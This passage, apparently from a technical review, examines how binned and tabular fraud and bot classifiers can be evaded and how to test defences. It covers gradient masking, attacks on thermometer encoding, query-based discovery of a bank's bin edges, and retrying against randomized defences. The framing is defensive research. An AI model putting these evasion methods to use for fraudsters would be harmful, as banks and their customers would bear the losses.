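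On Credit, merging raised LightGBM's robust accuracy by only 2.6 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Robust accuracy rose by 0.5 points for boosted stumps and 0.2 points for CatBoost, another boosted-tree library. Random forests gained 11.5 points but were still less robust than LightGBM without merging.

A likely reason is that the cost of changing the merchant city in the experiment depends on distance. The fraudster is assumed to travel to the new city at $0.10 per kilometre, so $100 covers 1,000 km. If three cities lie in a line, each 700 km from the next, the fraudster can afford to move between neighbouring cities but not from the first to the third. Merging only the first two still lets the fraudster swap the second for the third. Merging all three prevents this, but the classifier can then no longer distinguish the first city from the third, a difference the fraudster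 could not afford to fake.

Merging works best when an attacker can easily swap values within a group but not between groups. Free email services form such a group. Account ages and reply counts do not, because larger changes are steadily harder to make, so any boundary will separate nearby values that are easy to swap. For binning those features, the result on Credit is probably a better guide than the more impressive result on IEEE-CIS.

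### The merging experiment

Kireev and colleagues also varied how much they merged values for boosted stumps on the Bank Account Fraud dataset. As a control, they gave the values random vectors and merged those in the same way.

| Merging setting | Learned vectors, clean | Learned vectors, robust | Random vectors, clean | Random vectors, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 74.9% | 48.3% | 74.5% | 49.1% |
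| 0.02 | 74.5% | 48.3% | 71.9% | 44.8% |
| 0.05 | 74.1% | 51.9% | 71.7% | 44.7% |
| 0.1 | 71.9% | 61.4% | 71.7% | 44.7% |
| 0.15 | 71.6% | 70.9% | 71.7% | 44.7% |
| 0.2 | 68.1% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 47.3% |

At a setting of 0.15, the two versions have almost the same clean accuracy, so both kinds of merging destroyed about the same amount of useful detail. Yet with learned vectors, robust accuracy is 70.9% and about 1% of all frauds could be altered to escape the classifier, compared with 44.7% and 54% with random vectors. The gap is due to which values the method merged, since the amount of coarsening cannot explain it.

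The email example shows how random merging can make evasion easier. Suppose the four domains have equal numbers of records and contribute 0.9 (free A), 0.7 (free B), −0.3 (paid) and −1.1 (closed) to the fraud score. Moving from A to B lowers the score by 0.2 for $0.10. If the defender merges A with B, that swap no longer changes the score, and the next useful one costs $50. If the defender instead merges A with paid and B with closed, the averages are 0.3 and −0.2. The $0.10 swap then lowers the score by 0.5, because B is averaged with a low-scoring domain that fraudsters could never obtain.

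Coarsening is therefore not a defence in itself, but ordinary bins, unlike random groups, join neighbouring values. Where larger changes are harder for an attacker to make, neighbouring values are the easiest to swap. Binning stops swaps within a bin from changing the classifier's input, but easy swaps across a bin edge still change it.

With learned vectors, a setting of 0.02 gained nothing and 0.05 gained only 3.6 points, presumably because an attacker who loses one easy swap can use another. Most of the gain came between 0.05 and 0.15. Beyond 0.15, almost no gap remained, and further merging lowered both figures.

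The alternating training mattered too. Vectors from ordinary adversarial training never got robust accuracy above 55.1% at any setting.

The main result for stumps on Bank Account Fraud, 68.1% clean and 67.7% robust, matches the bottom row of the table. Lighter merging would apparently have been better on both measures. The paper's list of settings gives 0.9 for every dataset, which is inconsistent with that row, so anyone repeating the work would need to check the published code. The table has no error ranges, so a difference of a point or two may be noise.

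### What the experiments leave open

These results measure the effect of merging, not of binning itself, because the unmerged classifiers use the same 10 bins as the merged ones. Kireev and colleagues mention that neural networks could take numeric features directly, but they did not test an unbinned version of the method.

The attacks also barely test the numeric bins. On IEEE-CIS, the features the attacker can change are all categories, and a different card costs more than the budget allows. On Bank Account Fraud, changing income requires a $10 payslip, which exceeds the $1 budget. The attacker can change how many recent applicants share the applicant's postcode by changing the address for about $1, and can increase the count of email addresses for $0.10. Both prices are the same regardless of the size of the change, so the distance to a bin edge doesn't affect the attacker's cost.

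The comparison omits a simpler defence, which is to delete the feature. Any change of device type on IEEE-CIS costs $0.10, so a thorough merger would put every device type in one group, which has the same effect as deletion. A defender could delete the feature in a minute without a neural network. Merging has to outperform deletion to justify the extra work, and it plausibly would for email domains, where some values are cheap and others are ones an attacker can't get.

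The researchers describe their prices as estimates that may fluctuate, and they leave the effect of wrong prices to future work. If a $50 email address fell to $5, it would come within a $10 budget, and attackers would have a new way to evade a classifier that had kept it separate. A larger budget also brings more values within reach. When the researchers trained networks for a range of budgets on IEEE-CIS, accuracy fell steeply as the budget rose towards $1, levelled off, and fell again once the more expensive email addresses became affordable. A defender should therefore test a merged classifier somewhat above the budget it was built for.

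Training for too long can also reduce robust accuracy without anyone noticing. With a $100 budget on IEEE-CIS, robust accuracy on test records rose from 51.5% after one pass to 61.2% after fifteen, then fell to 52.1% after thirty. The researchers avoided this by training for fewer passes, which works only if someone measures robust accuracy during training.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a direct successor in 2025 or 2026. Zeng and colleagues, whose August 2026 benchmark includes IEEE-CIS, do not test merging and leave budgets measured in money to future work. In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (2024), Zhou, Han and colleagues instead penalise a model during training for being sensitive to its categorical features. They report average gains of between 0.4% and 12.2% in accuracy under attack over the best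 existing robust training methods.

The closest recent evidence is *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11,055 websites described by 30 features with up to three values each: suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The study scored changes by effort, with one unit for a change a phisher can make within a day and four units for one that takes weeks. For each of four kinds of classifier, with accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%, the median minimum effort needed to evade detection was 2 units. Three low-effort features accounted for over 80% of the changes.

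The researchers then cut the list to eight features, most of them slow to change, such as domain age. They kept one that is easy to change, the site's security certificate. Accuracy fell to between 87% and 90%, but the median cost of evasion stayed at 2, and at least 97% of the lowest-cost evasions began with the certificate. This resembles the lightest settings in the merging experiment, where blocking a few swaps did not make evasion harder because others remained.

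Allagan and colleagues go too far in concluding that no classifier can push the cost of evasion above that of the cheapest swap unless the features or the prices change. Their proof assumes that a certain share of sites can already evade the classifier with a single cheapest swap, but whether they can depends on the classifier. All four of their classifiers were trained in the ordinary way. A classifier that gave the same score to every kind of certificate could not be evaded with that swap, even if the feature stayed in the table.

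Adversarial training can improve robustness without merging any values. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments on IEEE-CIS, it raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 40.1% to 72.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 79.0% to 74.9%. Merged LightGBM did better than that network on both measures. On Bank Account Fraud, the network did better on both, with 70.9% clean and 70.4% robust accuracy against 68.1% and 67.5% for merged LightGBM. A team that can run a neural network in production should therefore try adversarial training before merging anything.

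## Testing whether the protection is real

A classifier can have high robust accuracy because it is hard to evade, or only because the test attack missed evasions that exist. Binning makes such misses likely because most standard attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's score, which is zero almost everywhere when features are binned. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a binned classifier look safer than an unbinned one even when the unbinned one is harder to evade.

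### A slope attack on the staircase

The bot detector in the earlier example lowers its score by 0.5 at the end of every 100 days of account age. Suppose a flagged account is 1,290 days old and has a margin of 0.3. A gradient-based attack calculates how the score would change if the account were very slightly older. The change is zero, so the attack leaves the age alone. The defender counts the account as safe, although waiting ten days would get it past the detector. On the unbinned slope, the same attack would find that the account could evade detection by waiting 60 days. A defender who trusted this test would therefore choose the binned classifier, even though it is easier for this account to evade.

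Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call missing or wrong slopes of this kind "shattered gradients" and built an attack that gets around them. The attack computes the score with the real classifier but takes the slope from a smooth stand-in. For the bot detector, the stand-in could be the original line, which falls by 0.005 per day. An attack that moves four days at a time goes from 1,290 to 1,294 and then 1,298 days without changing the real score. Because the line still slopes downwards, the attack continues to 1,302 days, where the real score falls by 0.5. When the researchers also used stand-ins to compute the score, the attacks became far weaker or failed completely.

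A straight line approximates one-hot bins poorly when their weights are uneven. In the earlier example, a bot posting 19 tweets a day could evade detection by posting one more, because the next bin had a lower weight. A line fitted through all four weights slopes upwards, so an attack that followed it would reduce the number of tweets and miss this evasion. Trying every reachable bin directly, as in the graph search, avoids the problem. This is usually feasible with a dozen features, but an image has too many pixels.

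### Thermometer encoding and its refutation

The best-known defence based on binning is thermometer encoding, which the weightless neural networks described earlier also use. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. It was meant to stop neural networks from responding almost linearly to their inputs, because many researchers blamed that near-linear response for the networks' vulnerability.

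Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, combined this coding with adversarial training. They reported that the combination raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.0% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and from 93.2% to 94.3% on MNIST. To deal with the missing slopes, they designed a special attack for the coded inputs and used it for both training and testing.

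That attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt step in the coding with a gradual ramp to compute slopes, but used the real coding to compute the classifier's prediction. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each colour value by up to 0.031, or about 8 levels out of 256.

| Network | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
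|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

An adversarially trained network without the coding kept 47% accuracy under a standard gradient attack, so adding the coding made the network less robust. According to Athalye and colleagues, this is probably because the coded network had trained against the weak attack and could not withstand the stronger one. For the network with ordinary training, half the permitted change was enough to reduce accuracy to 1%.

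In the original experiments, altered images made for a different network, without using the coded network's gradients, cut the coded network's accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack, which had full knowledge of the coded network, left it at 80%. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been missing evasions.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the same conference and found that seven relied on unusable slopes. They defeated six of these completely and one partly.

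Most of the other warning signs they list also apply to fraud data. The protection is suspect if a larger attack budget doesn't let more records through, or if random changes find evasions that a gradient attack misses. A defender can check a binned classifier for missed evasions by moving each changeable feature into every other bin, one at a time. With ten changeable features and 20 bins each, that takes 190 trials per record.

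They also check that an attack succeeds every time when there is no limit on the size of its changes, as it should. In fraud detection, this holds only if the defender also lifts the restrictions on which features can change. An attacker who could set every field could copy the record of an approved customer, so an attack that still fails then is faulty. With realistic restrictions in place, an attack may fail because the protection is real.

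### Can better bins rescue the idea?

Thermometer encoding used evenly spaced bin edges regardless of the data. Chen, Wu and colleagues asked whether bins fitted to the data would do better against an adapted attack. They first tested simple binning on CIFAR-10, training networks normally and then retraining them on binned images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2 levels out of 255.

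| Levels per colour channel | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (no binning) | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% | 6.1% |
| 16 | 94.2% | 13.8% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 46.4% |

Coarse bins did help, but they greatly reduced clean accuracy. An adversarially trained network without bins had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.5% accuracy when the attacker could make changes four times as large. Adding bins to that network raised its accuracy under attack by less than two points at best. These results also cast doubt on the 79% accuracy that Panda and colleagues measured with four brightness levels against a single-step attack with changes of up to 8.

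Chen, Wu and colleagues then built codebooks, lists of representative colours chosen from the training images. Their main method picks the most common colour, removes every colour within a set distance of it, and repeats until the list is full. They then replace each pixel's colour with the nearest one on the list.

The codebooks were better at preserving accuracy than at stopping attacks. Simple binning with eight levels in each of three colour channels gives 512 possible colours, close to the 500 in the codebook. Before the network was retrained, clean accuracy was 91.2% with the codebook and 83.7% with simple binning, but accuracy under attack was only 9% with either. After retraining, accuracy under attack was 19.8% with the codebook and 28.1% with simple binning.

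Fitting the bins to the data helped on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. A retrained network using two levels chosen by clustering was 51.5% accurate under attack, compared with 41.4% for two evenly spaced levels, and its clean accuracy was also slightly higher. This agrees with the paper's theory about well-separated clusters. Fitted bin edges should therefore help more on counts with real gaps than on a smoothly spread feature such as account age.

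### Evidence that a better attack cannot overturn

A defender can sometimes prove that a record is safe. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this for MNIST. For each pixel, they listed the levels that an attacker could push it into, then ran the classifier on every combination of those levels. If every combination gave the right digit, no attack within the limit could succeed, whatever method it used.

The researchers certified 96.4% of the test images against changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure fell to 69.0% at 0.15 and 4.3% at 0.3, mostly because they gave up on any image with more than about 34 million combinations, which would have taken too much computation. The model still classified 97.2% of the images correctly under an attack at 0.3, so the true share that can withstand any change of that size could be anywhere between 4.3% and 97.2%.

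Fraud records are much easier to check this way. If an attacker can change ten features and can reach at most three bins in each within the budget, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. The check works for any classifier that receives only bins, including a neural network with no useful gradient. It lets the attacker spend the whole budget on every feature at once, so a record that fails may still be safe. The defender can then run the exact cost search on that record.

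### What FraudBench adds

Fraud data complicate testing further because an attack can fail by producing infeasible records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and lists agreement between related features as one requirement for feasibility.

FraudBench, an August 2026 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, measures how much the handling of these requirements affects the result. It keeps numerical features continuous, so it does not test binning. Its main experiments attack a small neural network with a ten-step gradient method. The attack can change each processed feature by at most 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features.

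The researchers repeated the attack on the same networks under four protocols:

- The unconstrained attack ignores feasibility.
- Filtering afterwards runs the same attack and then discards the infeasible records.
- Repair during the attack corrects the record after every step, so that the next step starts from a corrected record.
- Repair with a mask also freezes the features that a real attacker could not change.

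The table gives results averaged over three runs. An evasion here is a change in the classifier's verdict. On unaltered records, PR-AUC was 0.433 for IEEE-CIS and 0.308 for Lending Club.

| Protocol | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: feasible evasions | Lending Club: PR-AUC | Lending Club: feasible evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.075 | 0 | 0.105 | 3.7 |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.433 | 0 | 0.306 | 3.7 |
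| Repaired during the attack | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.105 | 2,071.0 |
| Repaired, with a mask | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.105 | 2,832.3 |

The counts are not comparable between datasets because, going by the benchmark's sampling, the IEEE-CIS test set has about 410 frauds and the Lending Club test set has about 5,400 defaults. Within each dataset, the protocol changes the conclusion. A lender that filtered out infeasible evasions after the attack would find about four feasible ones and might think its network was secure, but an attack that respected the rules from the start found more than 2,800 against the same network.

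On Lending Club, much of the difference comes from a formula that links the monthly instalment to the loan's size, interest rate and length. A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,500 without changing the instalment, the two no longer match and the filter discards the record. The repair recalculates the instalment as $315.54, so the attack can continue.

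Freezing some features raised the number of feasible evasions from 2,071 to 2,832, even though it gave the attacker fewer options. According to the published success rates, the attack with repair alone changed about 2,830 verdicts, but only 73% of those records were feasible. The mask left the total almost the same and made every altered record feasible, presumably because it kept the attack away from fields whose rules it had been breaking. On IEEE-CIS, by contrast, the mask removed nearly all the evasions because the network relied heavily on features that the attacker could not change.

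### Why one-hot codes stop the attack

On IEEE-CIS, no evasions from the unconstrained attack were left after infeasible records were filtered out, because the attack broke the one-hot codes. Suppose a feature encodes three card brands and the customer's card is (1, 0, 0). An attack that can move each number by 0.1 might produce (0.9, 0.1, 0), which changes the score but matches no real card.

The repair sets the largest number in each code to one and the rest to zero, which turns (0.9, 0.1, 0) back into (1, 0, 0). With a limit of 0.1, it always restores the original category, because the original position never falls below 0.9 and no other position rises above 0.1. The 93.7 feasible evasions therefore came from changes to other features, not from swaps between the categories that the repair covers.

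When the benchmark is used on a binned classifier, the attack needs to change the account age in days and let the classifier do the binning. If age were one-hot coded into 20 bins before the attack, the attack would nudge the coded numbers and the repair would put the account back in its original bin. An account one day short of an edge would then look as safe as one in the middle of a bin. If every changeable feature were binned this way, the benchmark would find no evasions, regardless of the number of bins or the position of their edges. Raising the limit above 0.5 would let the attack switch bins, but would make a move to the furthest bin as easy as a move to the next one.

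### Tree models and attacks without slopes

Boosted trees have the same problem even when their inputs are continuous, because their scores change only at the trees' split thresholds. The gradient is zero everywhere else, so a gradient-based attack on XGBoost returns the record unchanged, and the classifier's accuracy "under attack" equals its accuracy on unmodified records. Zeng and colleagues label these results as reference figures and warn against treating them as evidence of robustness.

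One test uses Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the classifier's score. Without constraints, it cut XGBoost's PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS to 0.037, about what random guessing would achieve. Only 3% of the altered records were feasible, and PR-AUC was 0.548 after filtering for feasibility. Filtering also reversed the model ranking, which had put the neural network first and XGBoost last under the unconstrained attack.

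Testing with a single gradient-free attack is not enough either. On CCFD, a set of anonymised card payments, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which needs only the classifier's decision. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes to the inputs, so the comparison is not exact, but a defender who ran only Square Attack would have had little reason to worry. Where it is practical, the exact search over cut-offs avoids uncertainty about whether another attack would do better.

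Zeng and colleagues also tested some defences on the neural network, using repair with a mask. Adversarial training raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club. But they trained and tested the network against the same kind of attack, and this kind of testing also made thermometer encoding look so strong. Clipping extreme values to within three standard deviations of the mean helped on neither dataset. Wide bins at the ends of a range have a similar effect on extreme values, so they probably offer little protection against small changes elsewhere.

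### Finding a secret edge

An attacker can find an unknown bin edge by querying the classifier and repeatedly halving the interval that contains the edge. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 10,000 with a single edge, and the score differs between the two ends. The attacker tries 5,000. If the score matches the one at 0, the edge is higher; otherwise, it is lower. After 14 queries, the interval is about 0.6 units wide, which is narrow enough to locate the edge to the nearest unit.

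More bins take more queries, but not many more. With 20 bins there are 19 edges, so finding all of them takes at most 19 × 14 = 266 queries once the attacker knows the scores at the two ends. (This assumes that every bin gives a different score.)

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports this kind of search on Amazon's prediction service, which used logistic regression with one-hot encoding and quantile bins by default, much like the Twitter bot detector. The researchers trained models on the service, then queried them as outsiders would, without access to the training data. They searched each numeric feature for the points where the output changed and then worked out the weights.

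For a model that predicts income from census data, recovering both the bin edges and the weights took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost $0.15. A simpler model with two features took 278 queries and cost $0.03. In every case, the copy gave the same answers as the original on all the inputs tested. The service made this easier by returning detailed scores and accepting queries with missing features.

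A bank usually reveals only whether it approved a payment, which hides any bin edge that does not change the decision. Those edges are of little use to a fraudster, though. A fraudster who knows one amount that the bank declines and another that it approves, with everything else the same, can still repeatedly halve the gap to find a point where the decision changes.

Queries against a bank are much more expensive, because each one may require a real payment or a new account. If each attempt costs a fraudster $5, the 14 attempts needed to find one edge cost $70. That might deter someone planning a single fraud, but it adds only 7 cents per fraud for someone planning 1,000. Moving the edges from time to time would make the fraudster pay to find them again, and the bank can look for runs of similar payments that close in on one amount. These measures may slow an attacker down, but the defender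 should still measure how hard evasion would be if the edges were public.

### Random edges

Another option is to make the binning random, so attackers have no fixed bin edge to find. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, tested a version of this on 1,000 photographs. They added random noise to each pixel, then replaced the pixel with the nearest of five colours chosen from the same image. Their attack was well adapted to the defence because it used a smooth stand-in for the choice of colour and averaged the slope over 100 random draws at every step.

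| Largest change allowed (out of 255) | No defence | Four fixed levels per channel | Noise only | Noise and random binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 20.4% | 57.3% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 8.7% | 29.9% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 11.4% | 29.4% |

Fixed bins barely helped. Noise provided most of the protection at the smallest limit, and binning added a good deal at the larger ones. Without the noise, accuracy under attack was very low. The defence also made the classifier less accurate on clean images. In a separate test with another network and half as much noise, clean accuracy fell from 97.1% to 88.6%.

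It is unclear how much of the protection would survive a stronger attack. Zhang and Liang could prove robustness on these photographs only for changes below 0.1 out of 255, far smaller than those in the table. Athalye and colleagues had already broken several random defences by averaging over the randomness. One of these defences, which resizes and pads each image at random, had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack in its original evaluation. Athalye and colleagues' attack cut that to zero, even though they counted it as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

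*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports a more moderate result, in which randomizing the defences made evasion harder but still possible. On 100 photographs, adapted attacks beat the fixed defences, including simple binning, with a distortion below 0.02. Beating the random versions required more than 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the setting.

A fraudster can also exploit the randomness by retrying. If an altered payment has a 30% chance of getting through each time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The bank can prevent this by fixing the random draw for each customer, so resubmitting a payment gives the same result, but a fraudster with many accounts still gets a new draw for each one. Some honest customers near the threshold would also be refused by chance, which a bank might find hard to explain.

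### A checklist for the test

- Start from raw values. The attack should change days, dollars and replies, then run the same binning, coding and classifier that the live system uses.
- Enforce the rules during the search. Keep related fields consistent and freeze whatever the attacker cannot change, instead of discarding impossible records at the end.
- Search across the edges. For each changeable feature, try the cheapest value in every reachable bin, and assume that the attacker knows where the edges are.
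- Check the attack on a case with a known answer. Place a flagged record one day or one dollar from an edge that would change its verdict, and confirm that the search finds the evasion.
- Price every change in money. If several attacks are available, run them all and keep the lowest cost found for each record.
- Report clean and robust results together. Give PR-AUC on unaltered records, the share of honest customers flagged, and the share of fraud that can evade at each of several stated budgets.

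## Comparing binning with defences that keep features continuous

A binned classifier that passes these tests may still be a worse choice than one that uses continuous features, such as account age in days and amounts in dollars. Several defences keep such features continuous and make evasion harder in another way, usually with some loss of clean accuracy. Their published results come from different data, attacks and measures, so few are directly comparable.

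### Removing what the attacker can change

The simplest alternative is to remove every feature the attacker can change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso do this by setting those features to zero in both training and testing, so altering them has no effect and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. They compare defences with this classifier and with an undefended one. A useful defence has to be harder to evade than the undefended classifier and more accurate than the one without the changeable features.

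The gap between the two varies by dataset. Removal lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3% on Twitter bots and from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS card payments. On HomeCredit, a set of about 300,000 home-loan applications, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing would give 50.1%.

For the Twitter detector, another defence could hardly improve on removing the features by more than 0.2 percentage points, or about seven accounts even if the test set contained all 3,400 in the dataset. Kireev and colleagues therefore tested no other defence on it. There is also little reason to choose bins carefully for features that the detector can do without.

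The list of changeable features may be incomplete. The paper lists prices for tweets, replies, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet, but not for account age, which its description of the attacker also mentions. If attackers can obtain older accounts, the defender has to remove age too, and the detector might lose much more accuracy.

Removing every changeable feature is too crude a defence for HomeCredit. Kireev and colleagues count 28 of the 33 features as changeable, including the hour of the application, which costs $0.10 to change, and the applicant's education level, which costs $1,000. Removing both treats them as equally easy to fake. A defence that takes these costs into account could keep using education level.

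### Training against an attacker with a budget

Kireev and colleagues build such a defence from adversarial training, in which the simulated attacker picks the affordable alteration that most increases the classifier's error. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over records of: max loss(f_θ(x′), y), subject to cost(x, x′) ≤ ε

where x is the original record, x′ is an altered version, y is the true label and ε is the attack budget. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's score f_θ(x′) is.

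Each numerical feature has one price per unit for increases and another for decreases, and both can vary from record to record. As in the merging method, a projection replaces any alteration that exceeds the budget with the nearest one within it.

Suppose the budget is $16, adding a reply costs $2 and deleting a tweet costs $1. A step proposes adding ten replies and deleting six tweets, which would cost $26. The projection reduces each change by an amount proportional to its price until the total fits the budget. It removes four of the added replies and two of the deletions, leaving six added replies for $12 and four deletions for $4. The projection can shrink a change to zero but never reverse it, so the direction of each proposed change determines whether the method uses the price of an increase or a decrease.

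The price of changing a feature does not always rise in proportion to the size of the change. In the HomeCredit experiment, each $10,000 operation on an external credit score, which runs from 0 to 1, halves the score's distance from 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Kireev and colleagues replace the score with log₂(1 − score), so that equal changes in the new value cost the same.

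The same transformation could also help a defender who wants bins. If every bin is 0.05 wide on the original scale, crossing a whole bin costs about $1,500 at a score of 0.5 and $10,000 at 0.9. If the bins had equal width on the transformed scale instead, they would all cost the same to cross.

Feeding one-hot bins into this training would be a mistake, though. The method treats one-hot features as categories and charges every swap at the price of the cheapest one. If the next age bin costs $5 to reach and the furthest costs $95, the simulated attacker pays $5 for either. The classifier would then give up accuracy to resist changes that no attacker could afford. (The later embedding method, which charges each swap its own price, avoids this particular problem.)

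On IEEE-CIS and HomeCredit, attackers found profitable evasions only when they spent more than the budget assumed in training. When a classifier was trained against a $10 budget, an attacker with $1,000 still made a high profit. But assuming too large a budget can lower accuracy. With an assumed budget of $30 on IEEE-CIS, accuracy fell so far that removing the three features was the better choice. Changing all three costs only $20.30, so an attacker with $30 can set them to anything, and a fully robust classifier gains nothing from using them.

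### Protecting the most valuable records

A fixed budget treats a $20 payment and a $2,000 payment as equally important. Kireev and colleagues' second version assumes that the attacker wants a profit of at least τ from each record, and sets a separate budget for each:

budget for a record = gain − τ, or zero if that is negative

For payments, the gain is the transaction amount. With τ at $500, a $400 payment has no attack budget and a $510 payment has $10. Any payment above $520.30 has enough budget to change all three features on IEEE-CIS. Ideally, the trained classifier would use those features for payments below $500 and ignore them for payments above about $520. A defender could approximate this without adversarial training by building two classifiers, one for each range.

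The approach worked well on HomeCredit, where an attacker gains a whole loan. Training with τ set to one million cut the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Fixed-budget training gave little protection against attackers who adjusted their spending to the size of the loan, and in some settings it raised their profit. Against attackers with a fixed budget, neither version was consistently better. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend the profit-based version when the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker they face.

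The main experiments assume that the attacker cannot change the gain. When the attacker could also alter payment amounts, every network trained with the defence was still harder to exploit than the undefended one, but stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection. Most fraudsters choose their own amounts, so lowering τ may not make the classifier safer in practice.

### Trees that expect records to move

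This kind of adversarial training needs a classifier with a usable gradient, so it doesn't work for boosted trees. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead change how a tree chooses its splits.

An ordinary decision tree tests many thresholds and splits at the one that best separates the classes. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of bots in the group. It is zero when the group contains only one class. The gain of a split is the impurity before it minus the size-weighted average impurity of the two groups after it.

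The ten accounts in the first binning example are four bots, aged 20, 44, 60 and 90 days, and six humans, aged 150 days or more. The impurity before any split is 0.48. A threshold at 120 days separates the classes perfectly, for a gain of 0.48. A threshold at 180 days puts the youngest human with the bots, for a gain of 0.32, so ordinary training chooses 120 days.

Now suppose that a bot's owner can wait up to 70 days before using it. The bots aged 60 and 90 days can then both pass 120, leaving two bots and six humans in the older group, and the gain at 120 falls to 0.18. No bot can reach 180, so the gain there is still 0.32 and robust training splits at 180. This split misclassifies one unaltered account but avoids the two errors that the attack would cause at 120.

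For each threshold, the method finds the records that could cross it and scores the split as if they had moved in the most damaging way. Twenty such records have more than a million combinations, too many to check for every threshold, so the method takes the records one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. The defender sets how far each feature can rise and fall, and can set different limits for fraudulent and honest records.

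Robust tree training can also choose the bin edges for a scorecard, because a tree's thresholds are bin edges. A defender could train a small robust tree on account age, use its thresholds as edges, and fit one weight per bin. Unlike quantile edges, these edges would tend to lie just beyond the values that known fraudulent accounts could reach. A large set of trees would produce so many thresholds that another edge would always be close by. Nobody appears to have tested robust trees for this purpose.

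### What robust trees cost on Twitter spam

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested their method on tweets with harmful links, using 25 features of the links and the accounts that posted them. They rated the downside for an attacker of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Deleting tweets has a negligible downside, for example, but posting many more has a medium one because it makes the account conspicuous.

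They used an exact solver to find the lowest evasion cost. The cost of changing a feature is the share of its range that the change covers, multiplied by 1, 2 or 4 for negligible-, low- or medium-cost changes. High-cost changes are impossible. An evasion cost of 0.106 could mean moving one negligible-cost feature by 10.6% of its range.

In the table, "reach" is the furthest an attacker could move a feature under the assumptions used in training, as a share of the feature's range. The four figures are for negligible, low, medium and high cost.

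| Training | Accuracy | False positive rate | Mean evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Reach of 8%, 4%, 2%, 0% | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| Reach of 12%, 6%, 3%, 0% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Reach of 32%, 16%, 8%, 0% | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |
| Same 3% reach for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Same 10% reach for every feature | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

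The paper emphasises the 10.6-fold increase in evasion cost from the classifier in the third row, but the one in the second row looks like a better choice for most purposes. It raises the cost almost as much, 9.9-fold, and adds far fewer false positives. On the 71,070 harmless test tweets, the ordinary classifier flagged about 630, the second-row classifier about 1,460 and the third-row classifier about 2,910.

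Training against a stronger assumed attacker did not reliably give more protection. When training allowed the attacker the widest cost-based range of feature changes, evasion became easier again and false positives more than doubled compared with the third row. Perhaps so many records could cross every useful threshold that training had no good split left.

The defence in the last row ignores prices yet has the highest evasion cost, so ignoring prices does not always weaken protection. However, this defence flags about one harmless tweet in eight.

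Differences in model size complicate the comparison with ordinary training. The ordinary classifier had 30 trees of up to 8 levels, while each robust classifier had 150 trees of up to 24. The larger size may account for some of the 10.6-fold increase, although it could also have made the robust classifiers easier to evade. Comparisons among the robust classifiers are more reliable because they are all the same size.

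### When one change moves several features

The changes discussed so far each affect one feature, but in a payment system, changing a single transaction can also alter totals, counts and averages. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method from the fraud-detection company Feedzai that carries each change through to these aggregate features.

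Suppose a card has made six payments totalling $620 in the past 24 hours, and the classifier has bin edges at five payments and $500. If the fraudster delays the next payment by an hour, two earlier payments may drop out of the 24-hour window, leaving four payments totalling $480, so that one delay crosses both edges. An attack that altered the count and the total separately would need two changes to cross the same edges, and might produce a pair of values that no real payment history could have.

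The method can update some aggregates exactly. If payments in the past hour total $1,200 and the fraudster cuts the current one from $100 to $50, the new total is $1,150. Delaying a payment is harder to account for because it changes which payments belong in the window. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop, the method looks up the average value for the new hour. For small groups, such as the payments on one card, a separate model estimates the new values. The researchers dropped the aggregates they could not estimate well, which barely affected the baseline classifier.

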